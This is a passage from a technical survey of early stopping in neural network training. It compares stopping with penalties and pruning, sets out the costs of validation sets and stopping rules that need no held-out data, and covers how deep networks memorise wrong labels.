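Without precautions, networks failed on new data almost from the start of training. With weight elimination, the predictions explained 2.5% to 4% of the variance in the test sets, a correlation of about 0.21. This was significantly better than chance. Only one or two of the five hidden units remained. Adding strong random noise to the inputs during training worked about equally well. The same procedure found nothing predictable in a randomly shuffled series or in the series run backwards, so the result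 was probably not an artifact of the method.

Weigend and colleagues did not compare weight elimination with early stopping. If networks trained without precautions really do perform badly almost from the first epochs, early stopping would have helped little. Their procedure did borrow an idea from early stopping. They used held-out data to help choose a target for the training error, and did not try to push the error below it. After the error reached the target at about epoch 230, further training mainly removed weights. The target serves the same purpose as the noise level in the discrepancy principle. In *Predicting the Future* (1990), the same three researchers had used both a validation set and weight elimination on sunspot numbers and on a chaotic series from a simulated computer system.

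### Stopping against pruning and penalties

Finnoff, Hergert and Zimmermann (1992), in *Extended Regularization Methods for Nonconvergent Model Selection*, made the broadest comparison. They called stopped training a true innovation of neural network research because it treats every set of weights reached during training as a candidate model, whereas older statistical methods consider only the end points. Numerical analysts had already been choosing among iterates for years, but without a validation set.

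Finnoff and colleagues generated data from known formulas, five without noise and eleven with it. For each formula they drew six datasets and ran 16 methods on each. Most networks had ten hidden units, and training sets ranged from 200 to 1,400 examples. They ranked the methods on each problem, giving the same rank to methods whose results did not differ significantly. The table shows the average ranks of six methods, where 1 is the best.

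| Method | Data without noise | Data with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, switched on once overfitting begins | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Repeated pruning of weights that a statistical test finds unimportant | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Early stopping, with a smaller learning rate after overfitting begins | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Early stopping, with a constant learning rate | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Weight decay throughout training | 5.8 | 3.7 |
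| Training to convergence with no other precaution | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Early stopping clearly beat training to convergence. It also beat weight decay of constant strength, by a wide margin without noise and a narrow one with it. Both forms of stopping did worse than methods that pruned the network or added a penalty when overfitting began, then continued training. Prechelt later cited the group's work for the view that stopping is better than regularisation in many cases. The rankings are consistent with that view for constant penalties, but not for penalties added when overfitting begins.

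Ranks don't show how large the differences were, and the order of the methods varied greatly from one problem to the next. Constant weight decay tied for first place on three of the noisy problems. Because of this variation, Finnoff and colleagues warned against judging methods on a single dataset, particularly a small one.

### Where weight penalties and Bayesian methods did better

One task on which early stopping lost clearly was to tell whether a pattern of ten bits had moved one place to the left or to the right. Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Adaptive Soft Weight Tying using Gaussian Mixtures*, gave a small network 100 training cases and kept 1,000 for validation. Each method started from the same ten sets of initial weights. These were the average test accuracies:

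| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation without precautions | 67.3% |
| Early stopping on the validation set | 83.5% |
| Weight elimination | 89.8% |
| Soft weight-sharing, 5 groups | 95.6% |
| Soft weight-sharing, 10 groups | 97.1% |

Soft weight-sharing is a penalty that pulls weights towards a few common values, which the network learns as it trains. A good shift detector repeats the same weights for each position in the pattern, so this penalty's assumption held for the task. Early stopping from small weights assumes only that weights in weak directions are small. Nowlan and Hinton found that the best solutions had no large group of weights near zero, which may also explain why weight elimination did less well here. On yearly sunspot numbers, the weights settled into roughly one narrow and one broad group around zero, as weight elimination assumes. Which remedy worked best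 thus depended heavily on what good weights for the task looked like.

Bayesian regularisation also penalises the sum of the squared weights, but it estimates the strength of the penalty from the training data instead of a validation set. Neural Network Toolbox gives its test error on seven small regression problems next to that of early stopping:

| Data | Examples | Error with early stopping | Error with Bayesian regularisation | Ratio |
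|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball position from two sensors | 67 | 0.12 | 0.0013 | 92 |
| Sine wave, 2% noise | 41 | 0.13 | 0.0063 | 21 |
| Sine wave, 5% noise | 41 | 0.17 | 0.030 | 5.7 |
| Engine sensors, all data | 1,199 | 0.013 | 0.0026 | 5 |
| Engine sensors, a quarter | 300 | 0.019 | 0.0047 | 4 |
| Cholesterol, half the data | 132 | 0.14 | 0.093 | 1.5 |
| Cholesterol, all data | 264 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1 |

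The manual attributes the Bayesian method's advantage to the fact that it can train on all the data, while early stopping has to set some aside, which matters most when data are scarce. The smallest datasets show some of the largest ratios, but cutting the engine data to a quarter reduced the ratio from 5 to 4, so the amount of data cannot be the only cause. Low noise also favoured the Bayesian method, as the two sine waves show, because stopping early then mainly keeps the network from learning signal.

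Some of these figures look more like training failures than a fair measure of early stopping. A sine wave of amplitude 1 has a variance of 0.5, so if the test used one, an error of 0.17 means that the stopped network failed to capture about a third of the variance of a simple curve. The manual does not give the number of runs, and it advises users to train from several starting points because either method can fail. It adds that Bayesian regularisation generally takes longer to converge, and that the package's version does less well on classification because its approximation becomes inaccurate when outputs are close to their limits.

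### Overfitting without noise

The shift-detection task contained no noise, yet early stopping raised accuracy by 16 points. Finnoff and colleagues also saw overfitting on their noiseless data and concluded that it was wrong to equate overfitting with fitting noise. Bös (1995), in a study from the Japanese research institute RIKEN titled *A Realizable Learning Task which Exhibits Overfitting*, worked out one way this happens. The study used a teacher and a student with identical structure, each a single layer of N weights followed by the nonlinear output tanh(γh), where h is a weighted sum of the inputs. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and the gain γ sets how steep it is. For small γ the output is nearly linear, and for large γ it is nearly a switch between −1 and 1.

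With fewer examples than weights, the student can fit every example exactly. Bös calculated that, for large N, the weights of a student fully trained on αN examples have a correlation of √α with the teacher's. At small α, adding examples increases the error on new data if γ is above 1.34 and reduces it if γ is below 1.34.

For example, when γ = 5 and α = 0.1 (one example for every ten weights), the fully trained student has learned a tenth of the teacher's weight vector, measured by squared length, and has no information about the rest. For a typical input, the learned part leads it to predict 0.92, but the unseen part can easily reverse the sign of the teacher's output, so the average correct answer for inputs like this is only about 0.26. The student's overall error (half the mean squared difference) is about 0.53, compared with 0.42 for a student that always answers zero. Much smaller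 weights in the same direction would reduce the error to about 0.39.

The teacher's outputs are exact, but they vary unpredictably for a student without access to most of the teacher's weights, so the missing information acts like noise. For a linear student, the effects of the missing weights average out to zero and a full fit remains the best guess, but nonlinearity makes the full fit overconfident.

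Stopping early helps because the weights grow during training, so a network stopped earlier makes more cautious predictions. In Bös's simulations with 100 weights and 50 trials, early stopping avoided the overfitting he had predicted. He used the true error on new data to decide when to stop, although he reports that even small validation sets came close in preliminary tests.

Early stopping could also make the result worse on this task. For γ = 5 and α between about 0.5 and 0.7, the error falls, rises and then falls again during training, and a simple rule stops at the first minimum. Once α reaches about 0.6, the error is lowest at the end of training, so stopping at the first minimum gives a higher error than not stopping early.

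### The reach of small experiments

Because their networks were small, these researchers could train every size to the end and repeat runs from different starting weights, which was impractical with large networks. When they used artificial data, they also knew exactly how much noise it contained. Their evidence is therefore strong on a few points of principle, such as that networks with many more weights than examples can have good stopping points, and that overfitting can occur even when the data contain no errors.

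The size of the gain is much less certain. Most of these datasets had fewer than 2,000 examples, so a few lucky or unlucky cases could change a ranking, and which method did best often depended on whether the task suited a particular penalty. Several experiments also used test data to pick the best epoch, so their figures are closer to the most that early stopping could achieve than to what a user with a small validation set would get.

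The other difficulty is that the networks were small. Nearly all had one hidden layer, and the largest in the comparison by Caruana and colleagues had about 100,000 weights. Lawrence and colleagues report that speech researchers were already training networks with up to 1.5 million weights by 1994, but the careful comparisons did not extend to that size. Some networks were also not trained long enough to fit all their noise. When Morgan and Bourlard ended their noisy runs, even the largest network still got about 9% of its training points wrong, so the damage they measured came from partial memorisation, before interpolation.

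## The cost of held-out data, and stopping rules that need none

Nowlan and Hinton kept 1,000 examples for validation and trained on only 100. In practice, people rarely have that many examples to spare. The network cannot learn from the examples they hold out, and if they hold out only a few, the validation error becomes unreliable. Researchers have therefore worked out how many examples to hold out and looked for stopping rules that use only the training data.

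### Three costs of a validation set

The first drawback of held-out data is a smaller training set. Holding out 12,000 of the 60,000 images leaves the digit reader with a fifth less training data.

The second problem with held-out data is that the error estimate is noisy. If the network misclassifies 2% of all images, its error on 12,000 validation images will typically be off by about 0.13 percentage points, and on 1,200 images by about 0.40. Halving the noise takes four times as many examples. In *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (Mahsereci, Balles and colleagues, 2017), a classifier learned to tell malignant from benign breast tumours with 200 examples, 60 of them held out. The validation loss fell throughout training, so it would not have triggered early stopping, even though the loss on a much larger test set rose.

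The third cost is optimism: the lowest of many noisy validation errors tends to be below the network's true error. Suppose the digit reader's true error is 2% after each of 20 epochs, and that between any two epochs 0.5% of the images switch from right to wrong or back. The lowest of the 20 validation errors will on average be about 0.09 percentage points too low with 12,000 validation images, and about 0.27 too low with 1,200. Only the switches matter, because errors that the network makes at every epoch shift all 20 values equally. Checking 100 times instead of 20 would increase the optimism by about a third if the extra checks were equally independent, and by less in practice, because neighbouring checks see nearly the same network. A separate test set gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen network's error, but does not correct a bad choice of epoch.

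Toner (2024) argues in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* that when training labels are noisy, clean validation labels are unnecessary in many typical settings, because accuracy on equally noisy validation labels finds a near-optimal stopping point. For example, if 40% of the labels are wrong and spread evenly over the other nine classes, a network with true accuracy a has an expected score of 0.044 + 0.556a on the noisy labels. The epoch with the highest true accuracy therefore also has the highest expected score. But a one-percentage-point gain in true accuracy raises the expected score by only 0.56 points, so detecting it takes a larger validation set.

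### The best fraction to hold out

Holding out more examples improves the estimate of the network's error but makes the network worse, because fewer examples are left for training. Amari, Murata and colleagues (1997), in *Asymptotic Statistical Theory of Overtraining and Cross-Validation*, calculated the best compromise for a network with m weights and n examples, where n is much larger than m. They assume that some setting of the weights, the true weights, describes exactly how the labels arise, including their randomness. The loss is the cross-entropy, and the excess error is the network's loss minus the loss of the true weights. A network trained to the end on all n examples has an average excess error of m/(2n).

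Even stopping at the ideal moment would barely improve on training to the full solution. After a suitable rescaling of the weights, the last part of training follows a nearly straight line towards the full solution, and the best stopping point is the point on that line nearest to the true weights. About half the time, every step along the line brings the weights closer to the true ones, so stopping early doesn't help. Otherwise, the line is almost perpendicular to the direction from the full solution to the true weights, because two random directions in a space with many dimensions nearly always are. The nearest point is then very close to the full solution. On average, ideal stopping reduces the excess error to (m − ½)/(2n), the same as removing half a weight. For a network with 100 weights, that lowers the excess error by 0.5%.

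A real stopping point also depends on the validation set. If a fraction r of the examples is for validation, the average excess error is

[(2m − 1)/(1 − r) + 1/r] / (4n).

The first term grows with r because fewer examples remain for training. The second shrinks with r because a larger validation set gives a more accurate stopping point. The second term does not depend on m, since the validation set is used to choose only one number, the position along the path. The sum is smallest at r = 1/(1 + √(2m − 1)), which is close to 1/√(2m) for large m.

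For m = 100 the best fraction is about 7%. The formula gives these increases in excess error over training to the end on all the examples:

| Held out | Increase in excess error |
|---|---|
| 1% | 51% |
| 3% | 19% |
| 7% | 14% |
| 20% | 27% |
| 50% | 100% |

Every entry is positive, so with this many examples validation-based stopping always does worse than training on all of them without stopping. Retraining on all the examples would not change the conclusion much, because it could gain only half a weight. Amari and colleagues note that Guyon and Kearns, using a different kind of bound, had found the same inverse-square-root pattern for the best split.

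### When examples are so plentiful that stopping gains nothing

Amari and colleagues tested the theory on networks with eight inputs, eight hidden units and 108 weights. A teacher network of the same design generated the labels by sampling from its output probabilities. They compared three procedures: training to the end on all the data, stopping based on a validation set, and stopping at the point where the network did best on 50,000 extra test examples. They averaged each result over 128 to 256 trials.

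With more than about 30 examples per weight (roughly 3,200 examples here), training to the end was best, and among the runs that held out data, those with the smallest validation fractions did best. With fewer examples, early stopping improved predictions greatly and the size of the split mattered little, although small validation sets gave more variable results when examples were scarce. When there are about as many examples as weights or fewer, Amari and colleagues advise against a simple split because it takes too much from an already small dataset. They recommend penalties on the weights or k-fold cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn.

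A right-angled triangle shows why the gain from early stopping depends on the number of examples. Let D be the distance from the starting weights to the true weights, and d the distance from the true weights to the full solution. In many dimensions, the lines from the true weights to the other two points are nearly perpendicular. If the path runs straight from the start to the full solution, its smallest squared distance from the true weights is d²D²/(D² + d²), compared with d² at the end. When d equals D, stopping at the closest point halves the squared error. When d² is a hundredth of D², it removes only about 1%. Since d² is about m/n in the rescaled weights, the gain shrinks toward zero as the number of examples grows.

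The threshold of 30 examples per weight comes from one small network, and today's networks have far fewer. The digit reader has about 407,000 weights, so it would need 12 million images to reach the threshold. The formula for the best split would set aside fewer than 70 of its 60,000 images, too few to measure an error rate of 2%. *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*, the 1995 conference version of the work, reports that the formula still gives a good split somewhat below the threshold, but not that far below it, where networks have more weights than examples.

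### Where a linear model can stop

For linear models with squared error, the possible stopping points usually form an ellipsoid that passes through the least-squares solutions for the training set and the validation set. Dodier (1995) derives this in *Geometry of Early Stopping in Linear Networks*. Validation error stops falling when the training path runs along a contour of the validation error. Because gradient descent follows the steepest path down the training error, the gradients of the two errors are perpendicular at that point.

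If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the ellipsoid is the sphere that Amari and colleagues use, with those two solutions at opposite ends of a diameter. If the strengths differ, the ellipsoid is longest in the weak directions. In the two-direction example, where the strengths are 1 and 0.01, it is 100 times as long in the weak direction as in the strong one.

Dodier also worked out how likely training is to stop at each point on its path. With an unlimited validation set, training stops at the point with the lowest true error. That point is still the most likely to be chosen when the set is finite, but the stopping points scatter around it, which raises the expected error. In a simulation with a fixed training set of 20 examples, Dodier drew 1,000 different validation sets of 20. Training stopped somewhere along the path in 701 cases. In 288, the validation error rose from the first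 step, so the procedure kept the initial weights and the model learned nothing. In the other 11, the error never rose. Dodier expected the geometry to be more complicated for nonlinear networks, where the surface of possible stopping points may be dented or come in separate pieces.

### Counting the weights in use

One way to do without a validation set is to estimate how far the training error understates the error on new data. For a linear model with d weights trained to the end, the Akaike information criterion adds 2σ²d/n to the average squared training error, where σ² is the variance of the noise. Wang, Venkatesh and Judd (1994), in *Optimal Stopping and Effective Machine Complexity in Learning*, extended this criterion to every step of training. Their rule is to stop at the step t that minimises

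training error + (2σ²/n) · Σ [1 − (1 − hsᵢ)ᵗ],

where h is the learning rate and sᵢ the strength of direction i. The terms in the sum are the filter factors from the section on gradient descent. A direction that training has fitted completely counts as one weight, and a direction that it has hardly touched counts as almost none. As training goes on, the sum grows to d and the rule becomes the ordinary criterion.

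The rule needs the strengths, the learning rate and the noise variance, and a wrong value for the variance can move the stopping point far from the best step. In the two-direction example, the criterion averaged over many datasets is lowest at step 7, which is the best step. If the user sets the noise variance to half its true value, the minimum moves to about step 146, and the total weight error rises from 0.048 to 0.29. The prediction error rises less, from 0.0103 to 0.0128.

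Wang and colleagues proved their results only for networks with fixed hidden units, where training changes just the output weights. For these networks, they also showed that the best stopping time grows only logarithmically with the number of examples, and that stopping at that point has the same effect as training a smaller network to the end.

### Balancing bounds on bias and variance

A second approach is to bound the bias and the variance mathematically and stop where the two bounds meet. Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto (2007), in *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, derived such a rule for kernel methods. In a simplified version, let n be the number of examples and T the training time, meaning the sum of all step sizes so far. Suppose the squared bias is at most a constant times T to the power −2r, where a larger r means a smoother true function, and the variance is at most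 a constant times T/n. The total is then smallest when T grows as n to the power 1/(2r + 1). With r = ½, a hundred times as many examples require ten times as much training. Because r and the constants are usually unknown, such a rule describes how the stopping time should grow with the data but not when to end a particular run.

Raskutti and colleagues made the stopping time computable. Their rule, rearranged, ends training just before the first step at which

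(σ²/n) · Σ min(Tsᵢ, 1) > 1/(4e²T),

where e is 2.718… and the sᵢ are now the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. The left side estimates the variance. The quantity min(Tsᵢ, 1) is a rough version of the filter factor, so the sum again counts the directions in use. The right side stands for a bound on the squared bias, which shrinks as training continues. With this rule, the error shrinks at the best possible rate for the families of kernels mentioned earlier. In simulations, the rule compared well with stopping on held-out data and with a criterion similar to that of Wang and colleagues, especially with many examples.

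The formula has no term for the size of the true function and assumes that the function's norm under the kernel is not much larger than 1. It also doesn't use the outputs, so two problems with the same inputs and the same noise get the same stopping time, even if one has its signal in the kernel's strong directions and the other in the weak ones. Like Wang and colleagues' criterion, the rule needs the noise variance, and it applies only to a fixed kernel.

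Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm*, avoid the need for a noise level. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of models can fit labels that are random plus and minus ones. For linear models it grows with the permitted length of the weight vector. Hoang and colleagues use it to show that the average absolute error on new data is, with high probability, at most

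average absolute training error + 2C‖w‖/√n + a constant,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and C a bound on the typical length of an input. Training reduces the first term and lengthens the weight vector, so the bound first falls and then rises. The rule stops at or shortly before its first minimum. Training a linear model from zero follows a known formula, so a computer can find that moment from the eigenvalues and the labels without running gradient descent.

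The rule works when there are many examples per weight. With heavy-tailed inputs, 256 weights and 16,384 examples, it gave step 45, and the best step on separate test data was 46. With only 512 examples, it gave step 0, meaning no training. It also fails when there are more weights than examples, because the length term outweighs the drop in training error almost immediately.

Hoang and colleagues tested the rule on MNIST. They trained a network with four hidden layers of ten units to distinguish 3s from 5s, then froze the hidden layers, reset the output weights to zero and applied the rule while retraining those ten weights. It chose step 342, close to the best step, 356, and the test loss at both was 0.1166. Training to the end gave 0.1172, so stopping early gained almost nothing. The corresponding losses for 0s and 1s were 0.0582 and 0.0590. These tests show that the rule can choose when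 to stop training a final layer, but not whether it would work for a deep network, since it played no part in training the hidden layers.

### Comparing the gradient with its own noise

Mahsereci and colleagues proposed a rule that works for any model trained by gradient descent. The training gradient is an average over n examples, so it would not be exactly zero even at weights where the gradient over all possible data is zero. At such a point, the component gₖ for weight k would vary by chance with a variance of Vₖ/n, where Vₖ is the variance of that component across individual examples. The rule stops training when the gradient is no larger than chance would make it:

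average over all weights of n·gₖ²/Vₖ < 1.

With random batches, the batch size replaces n. The only inputs are the gradients and their variances, and computing the variances makes each backward pass about 25% slower. In the harder experiments, Mahsereci and colleagues smoothed the quantity over time and computed it separately for each group of weights, because different layers learn at different speeds.

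The table shows where three of the rules would stop in the two-direction example, first as given and then with the true weights swapped, which puts most of the signal in the weak direction. It uses averages over many datasets, the correct noise level and, for the gradient rule, the variance at the true weights.

| Rule | Original weights (best step: 7) | Swapped weights (best step: about 138) |
|---|---|---|
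| Wang and colleagues | 7 | 138 |
| Raskutti and colleagues | 6 | 6 |
| Mahsereci and colleagues | 4 | 4 |

Only the first rule adapts to the swap, because it accounts for how much the training error is still falling. With a single dataset, its choice would vary widely, since signal and noise are equally strong in the weak direction. The gradient rule fails here because it averages over both directions. The weak direction's squared gradient is still about twice what chance would produce, but the strong direction's has almost vanished and pulls the average ratio below 1. The other two rules leave a total weight error above 0.95 instead of 0.51, although the prediction error is only about 0.019 instead of 0.015.

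The stopping rule of Mahsereci and colleagues assumes that training passes through better weights on its way to the full solution. When they chose starting weights from which this did not happen, the rule stopped too early.

Mahsereci and colleagues' largest test was a network with five hidden layers and about 12 million weights, trained on MNIST. Using a validation set meant training on 40,000 images and holding out 10,000, while the gradient rule allowed training on all 50,000. In three runs with random batches and different learning rates, the gradient rule did as well as the validation set or better. When every step used the full training set, the rule stopped training too early, and the test loss was about 0.12, against 0.09 with validation. They conclude that the rule is less stable than a large, reliable validation set.

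The gradient rule did better where examples were scarce. On the tumour data it stopped a little early, but its test loss was lower than any the model could reach with 60 of the 200 examples held out for validation. On SECTOR, a collection of company web pages sorted into 105 industries, the test loss levelled off without rising. The rule again stopped a little early but still beat validation, because it trained on 6,412 pages instead of 5,130. Much of its advantage in these tests came from the extra examples, and it might have been smaller against a validation procedure that retrained on all the data.

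### Watching for changes in predictions

The most extensive tests on deep networks are of Label Wave, a rule for training sets with many wrong labels. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, count the training examples whose predicted class changed since the previous epoch. They average this count over the last few epochs and stop at the average's first minimum, with some patience so that small fluctuations don't end training too early. The method needs only the network's predictions on its training set.

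Yuan and colleagues arrived at this rule by observing ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 40% of the labels randomly made wrong. At first the predictions became steadier as the test error fell. When the network began to fit wrong labels, the test error rose and the predictions became less steady, even for many correctly labelled images. Later the predictions settled again as the network memorised individual labels. The first minimum in prediction changes therefore came close to the best point to stop. This is an observed pattern that no theorem guarantees.

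The table gives test accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 40% wrong labels. The results for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, come from a deeper version of the network. The middle columns show the accuracy from stopping on validation sets of different sizes. The last column shows the best accuracy at any epoch, and finding that epoch requires the test labels.

| Data | 5% held out | 10% | 20% | 30% | Label Wave | Best epoch |
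|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.29 | 79.93 | 78.94 | 77.38 | 81.61 | 81.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.69 | 48.42 | 45.96 | 43.65 | 50.96 | 51.05 |

Holding out 30% instead of 5% lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 and by 6.0 on CIFAR-100, so the lost training images mattered more than the better estimate. Label Wave also beat every validation set when Yuan and colleagues combined it with six training methods designed for noisy labels. They did not compare it with retraining on all the images after validation, which would have recovered some of the loss. But in another experiment they calculated both quantities on equally small sets of images, and Label Wave still chose better epochs. The extra training data therefore cannot explain the whole advantage.

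They repeated the test with other networks, datasets, learning rates and batch sizes, and with 10% to 80% of the labels wrong. Stopping with Label Wave typically gave an accuracy within one percentage point of the best epoch's. In two of these settings the reported accuracy is higher than the best epoch's, which is impossible within a single set of runs, so small differences in these figures deserve little weight.

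The method depends on a temporary rise in the number of changed predictions. Yuan and colleagues state that it does not apply when there is very little or no label noise, because the rise may never come. Strong regularisation can also prevent the rise. They add that stopping early may be unnecessary in those cases, since the test error often keeps falling. Their basic experiments kept the learning rate fixed. Lowering it during training would probably make predictions steadier whatever the network was learning, and could hide or shift the minimum.

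## Deep networks trained on wrong labels or noisy images

Yuan and colleagues' stopping rule works only because a deep network fits most correct labels before it memorises wrong ones. There was no obvious reason to expect this order, since deep networks can fit even random labels.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave all 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 random labels and trained several networks on them. They used the same training settings as for the true labels, with no explicit regularisation. In the table, Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. The other two are plain networks with hidden layers of 512 units.

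| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

The networks took longer to fit the random labels than the true ones, but only by a small constant factor. They also fitted images made of random pixels, and did so faster than photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random images are easier to tell apart because they differ more from one another than photographs of the same class do. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels without any tuning.

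They also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n examples with d inputs each. Their CIFAR-10 images had 2,352 inputs after cropping, so about 102,000 weights would be enough, and every network in the table has more than ten times that many. When they randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

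A practitioner therefore cannot assume that a network is too small to memorise wrong labels. With the original labels, though, early stopping often helped little. Zhang and colleagues saw no potential gain on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, accuracy was 59.8% at the end of training and 63.2% at the best epoch without regularisation, and 67.2% and 72.6% with weight decay alone. They called these gains potential because they picked the best epoch using the test images.

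### Shared patterns before individual cases

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, tested whether networks fit real data example by example, as they fit noise. They trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 starting points and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. With random inputs, the examples differed in how often they were misclassified by no more than chance would produce. Some real examples were easy because they shared patterns with many others, which random inputs rarely do.

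Adding noisy examples to the training set increased the time needed to fit it much more than adding real ones did. A new photograph of a cat mostly repeats what the network has learned from other cats, but the network has to memorize each noisy example separately.

They then made between 20% and 80% of the training labels random. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy on the validation set peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as it fitted the random labels. To gauge how complicated the network's decisions had become, they measured the share of images whose predicted class changed when they altered the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. This share rose sharply as the network went from learning real patterns to fitting random labels.

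Of the regularisers they compared, dropout, which switches off random units at each training step, best slowed the memorisation of random labels without lowering accuracy on real ones. Slower memorisation leaves more time to stop training before the network fits the wrong labels.

### A theorem for clustered data

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved that a network with many more weights than examples can avoid fitting wrong labels if training stops in time. They assume that the training examples fall into K clusters of roughly equal size. Every input has length 1 and lies within a small distance ε₀ of its cluster's centre, and all members of a cluster have the same true label. Labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and those of different classes differ by at least δ. In each cluster, at most a fraction ρ of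 the examples have the label of another class instead of their own.

The network has one hidden layer, and gradient descent on the squared error changes only the weights into that layer. The hidden layer must be wide enough for the number of clusters, but the required width does not depend on the number of examples. If ε₀ is small enough and ρ is at most δ/8, then with high probability, stopping after a certain number of steps gives a network whose output is closer to the correct label than to any other for every input within ε₀ of a centre, including the training examples with wrong labels.

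Suppose a cluster has 100 nearly identical images of class +1, ten of them wrongly labelled −1. The average label is 0.8. Because the images are so similar, a change in the weights that raises the output for one raises it for all of them. This shared direction is therefore strong, and gradient descent soon brings the outputs for the whole cluster close to 0.8. The nearest class is +1, which is correct for all 100 images. To fit the ten wrong labels, the network has to separate those images from others that look almost the same. The directions that do this are weak, so they have small filter factors in the early steps, as in least squares.

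The limit on ρ follows from the same average. Labels lie between −1 and 1, so changing a fraction ρ of them moves a cluster's average by at most 2ρ. If ρ is at most δ/8, the average moves by at most δ/4, half the shift needed to bring it closer to another class. The other half leaves room for an imperfect fit. The theorem allows 25% wrong labels in each cluster with two classes at −1 and +1, where δ is 2, but only 2.8% with ten evenly spaced classes, where δ is 2/9.

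Real networks can tolerate far more wrong labels. Li and colleagues trained a network with 4.8 million weights on MNIST after giving half of the images random labels, which leaves about 45% of the labels wrong because one random label in ten is right by chance. When they stopped training early, the network gave nearly every training image its true class. After 200 epochs it had fitted almost all the wrong labels, and its test accuracy had dropped.

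### Why memorising takes the weights far from their start

A single wrong label is enough to require a network to give two similar inputs very different outputs, which it can do only by magnifying the difference between them. Li and colleagues proved that a network with random initial weights can fit two inputs a distance ε₀ apart, with labels δ apart, only after its weights have moved by at least about δ/ε₀, ignoring constants. With δ = 2 and ε₀ = 0.01, this is 200, and it rises to 2,000 if the inputs are ten times closer together.

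The weights have to move much less from their starting values to learn the correct labels than to fit the wrong ones. For tight clusters, the distance they move before early stopping has a bound that grows only with the square root of K and shrinks as the cluster centres become more distinct. Because gradient descent moves in small steps, it learns the correct labels long before it can fit the wrong ones. In a simulation with two clusters, 400 examples and 1,000 hidden units, about 15% of the labels were wrong. At iteration 80, the network's losses on correct and wrong labels were still clearly different, but by iteration 4,500 it had fitted the wrong labels too.

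This also explains why Li and colleagues recommend a penalty on the distance from the starting weights as an alternative to early stopping. Like the ridge penalty, it limits how far training can move the weights in the weak directions.

### Which assumptions real data break

Photographs of one class can differ widely, and a photograph of a cat may be closer to one of a dog than to most other photographs of cats. The theorem also needs correct labels to outnumber wrong ones by a good margin in every cluster, but human mistakes tend to gather on particular kinds of ambiguous image. If most images in a cluster have the same wrong label, their average points to the wrong class, and the network learns the mistake early as if it were signal.

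The network in the theorem is also simpler than networks used in practice. It has a single trained layer, and its activation function must be smooth, which rules out the common ReLU function, max(0, x). The number of steps to run depends on the cluster centres, which a user does not know.

Some of the structure seems to carry over. Li and colleagues computed the matrix of derivatives of a 20-layer network's outputs with respect to its weights, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars. Only 10 to 20 of the matrix's singular values exceeded a tenth of the largest, so it had few strong directions and very many weak ones. When 30% of the labels were random, the losses on correctly and wrongly labelled images were nearly separate after early stopping. At 50%, they began to overlap.

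### When the network changes its features

In this theorem the weights stay close to their starting point, where a network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, argue that such an analysis misses how networks learn features, and they study a small convolutional network that does learn them. One part of each input is a fixed pattern multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the true class, and the other is random numbers unrelated to the class. The proof tracks how strongly the weights line up with the pattern and with the random part of each training example.

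By the end of an early stage, the shared pattern has the greater influence, and the network assigns every training example its true class, even if the label is wrong. Later, as the training loss approaches zero, the random parts of some mislabelled examples outweigh the pattern and the network memorises their wrong labels. Its test error is then at least half the rate of wrong labels in whichever class has the lower rate. If 20% of the labels in each class are wrong, the test error is at least 10%.

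The size of the damage depends on an unusual test set. Each test input contains the random part of some training example, plus fresh noise, so a memorised example can directly mislead the network. Han and colleagues use this to represent features that occur in both training and test data but have no causal link to the class. The result also requires a particular balance between the strength of the pattern and the number of examples. It does not settle what happens in deeper networks, some of which do best after fitting all the random labels, as *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise* found.

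Wrong labels do harm because they stay the same across epochs, which gives the network time to learn them. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) analyses training that keeps flipping a small share of labels at random. At first the network learns the signal and memorises the noise at exponentially growing rates. Then the changing labels keep memorisation within a constant range while the network continues to learn the signal, so the flips partly replace early stopping.

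### Holding on to what the network learned early

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, showed that even a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy first learns the true classes and then memorises the wrong labels. They proved this for two clusters of points in a space with nearly as many dimensions as there are examples. This happens because each example's effect on the weights depends on the difference between the probability the model gives a class and the label.

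Suppose there are two classes and 20% of the labels are wrong. At the start the model gives both classes a probability of 0.5, so the gradient at the logit is the same size for every example. Because most labels are correct, the model moves towards the true rule. Once it gives the true class of every example a probability of 0.99, the gradient has size 0.01 for a correctly labelled example and 0.99 for a mislabelled one. The mislabelled examples then account for 96% of the sum of these sizes.

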